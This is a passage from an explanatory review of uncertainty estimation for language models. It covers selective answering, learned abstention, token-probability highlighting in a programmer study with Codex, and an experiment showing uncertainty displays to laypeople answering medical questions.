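| Mean token surprisal with probe | 6.2 | 15.8 | 52.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 8.4 | 10.9 | 41.1 |
| Semantic entropy with probe | 5.3 | 15.6 | 49.4 |

Mean token surprisal missed its targets badly. Adding the probe improved mean token surprisal on all three sets, but improved semantic entropy only on trivia. The largest gaps are hard to interpret because the paper uses a model's overall error rate whenever a threshold rejects every answer. The models got only 17% to 23% of the medical exam questions right, so large gaps there can mean that the system answered nothing, which is useless but not unsafe. The smallest gaps may be mostly due to chance, since if a system accepts 75 answers with a true error rate of 15%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

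Semantic entropy can fail to meet a strict error-rate target even when its AUROC is high. With Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, its AUROC was 0.81, yet no threshold brought the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly all the answers. Phillips and colleagues trace such failures to wrong answers with very low entropy, few of which are removed by a stricter threshold.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how much uncertainty scores help on questions where the models were already at least 95% confident. About a quarter of those answers were wrong. Rejecting the fifth of answers with the lowest token confidence raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 73.8% to 78.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures imply that 37% to 47% of the rejected answers were wrong, so reviewing them would have been worthwhile. But about two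 thirds of the errors were among the accepted answers.

A model can also learn to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that scoring a mistake the same as an abstention rewards guessing. It compares training Qwen3-14B to abstain against leaving the model unchanged and having a separate selector decide whether to show each answer. On trivia questions, the selector showed more answers than an earlier calibrated filter, and a smaller share of the answers it showed were wrong. The paper does not claim that this shows reliable abstention on other datasets.

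### Showing programmers the uncertain tokens

A system can highlight low-probability tokens for the user to check instead of sending whole outputs to a reviewer. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this can mislead programmers. When a model names a new variable, it might split its probability between "count", "total" and "n". Any of these names would work, but each has a low probability, so the system highlights the one the model chose and the programmer may look for a mistake that isn't there.

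The experiment compared two kinds of highlight on flawed code written by OpenAI's Codex model. One marked tokens the model was unlikely to generate, and the other marked tokens programmers were likely to edit. To identify the likely edits, six programmers first corrected each piece of code. Thirty other programmers then started from the flawed code and each completed three tasks, one with each kind of highlight and one with none. The two kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text.

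| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Average share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting unlikely tokens had no measurable benefit over showing no highlights. Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked likely edits instead of unlikely tokens, but the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. Highlighting unlikely tokens also hardly changed what programmers edited. Without any highlights, they left 77% of those tokens unchanged.

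The code shows why. In one task, the only mistake that the tests checked for was an extra "0". The probability highlights missed it but marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", which have many alternatives because they begin new parts of a program. In another task, Codex used syntax that does not exist in Python, including the keyword "end", and the highlights missed these errors too. Once Codex had started in the wrong syntax, the rest was probably easy to predict.

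The comparison favours highlighting likely edits, because the six programmers had corrected the same code that was used in the test. A tool for everyday programming would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet, and it would miss errors that programmers usually overlook. Neither kind of highlight can mark missing code, and several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct.

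### Showing uncertainty to people with medical questions

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions after reading GPT-4o mini's answer to each. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities, a third saw a confidence figure for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw one figure for the whole answer.

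| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| For each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| For each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Shading the uncertain words made people more likely to agree with the AI, though a warning should make them less likely to. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two changes had almost no net effect on accuracy. No group was significantly more accurate than the one that saw no uncertainty information.

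Some participants used the shading as an "attention guide", while others called it "visual noise". Agreement may have risen because words without shading looked confirmed, but the experiment did not test this. The figures for each reasoning step instead made people click links less often, on 32% of questions, down from 56%, apparently because they relied on the figures rather than checking for themselves.

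The experiment compares complete designs, so it can't isolate the effect of token probabilities. One group saw words shaded according to those probabilities, while the other two saw figures that the model generated as text. The experiment used uncalibrated scores, and better ones might have helped more.

The results also put numbers on the assumption that a review corrects errors. Without uncertainty information, participants rejected 48% of the AI's wrong answers and 17% of its right ones. If p is the probability that the AI is wrong, their review removes more errors than it adds only when

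0.48p > 0.17(1 − p)

or when p is above about 26%. Below that, escalating to these reviewers would lower accuracy even if their time were free. Specialists would presumably overturn fewer right answers, so a developer would need to measure both rates for the people who will actually do the reviewing.
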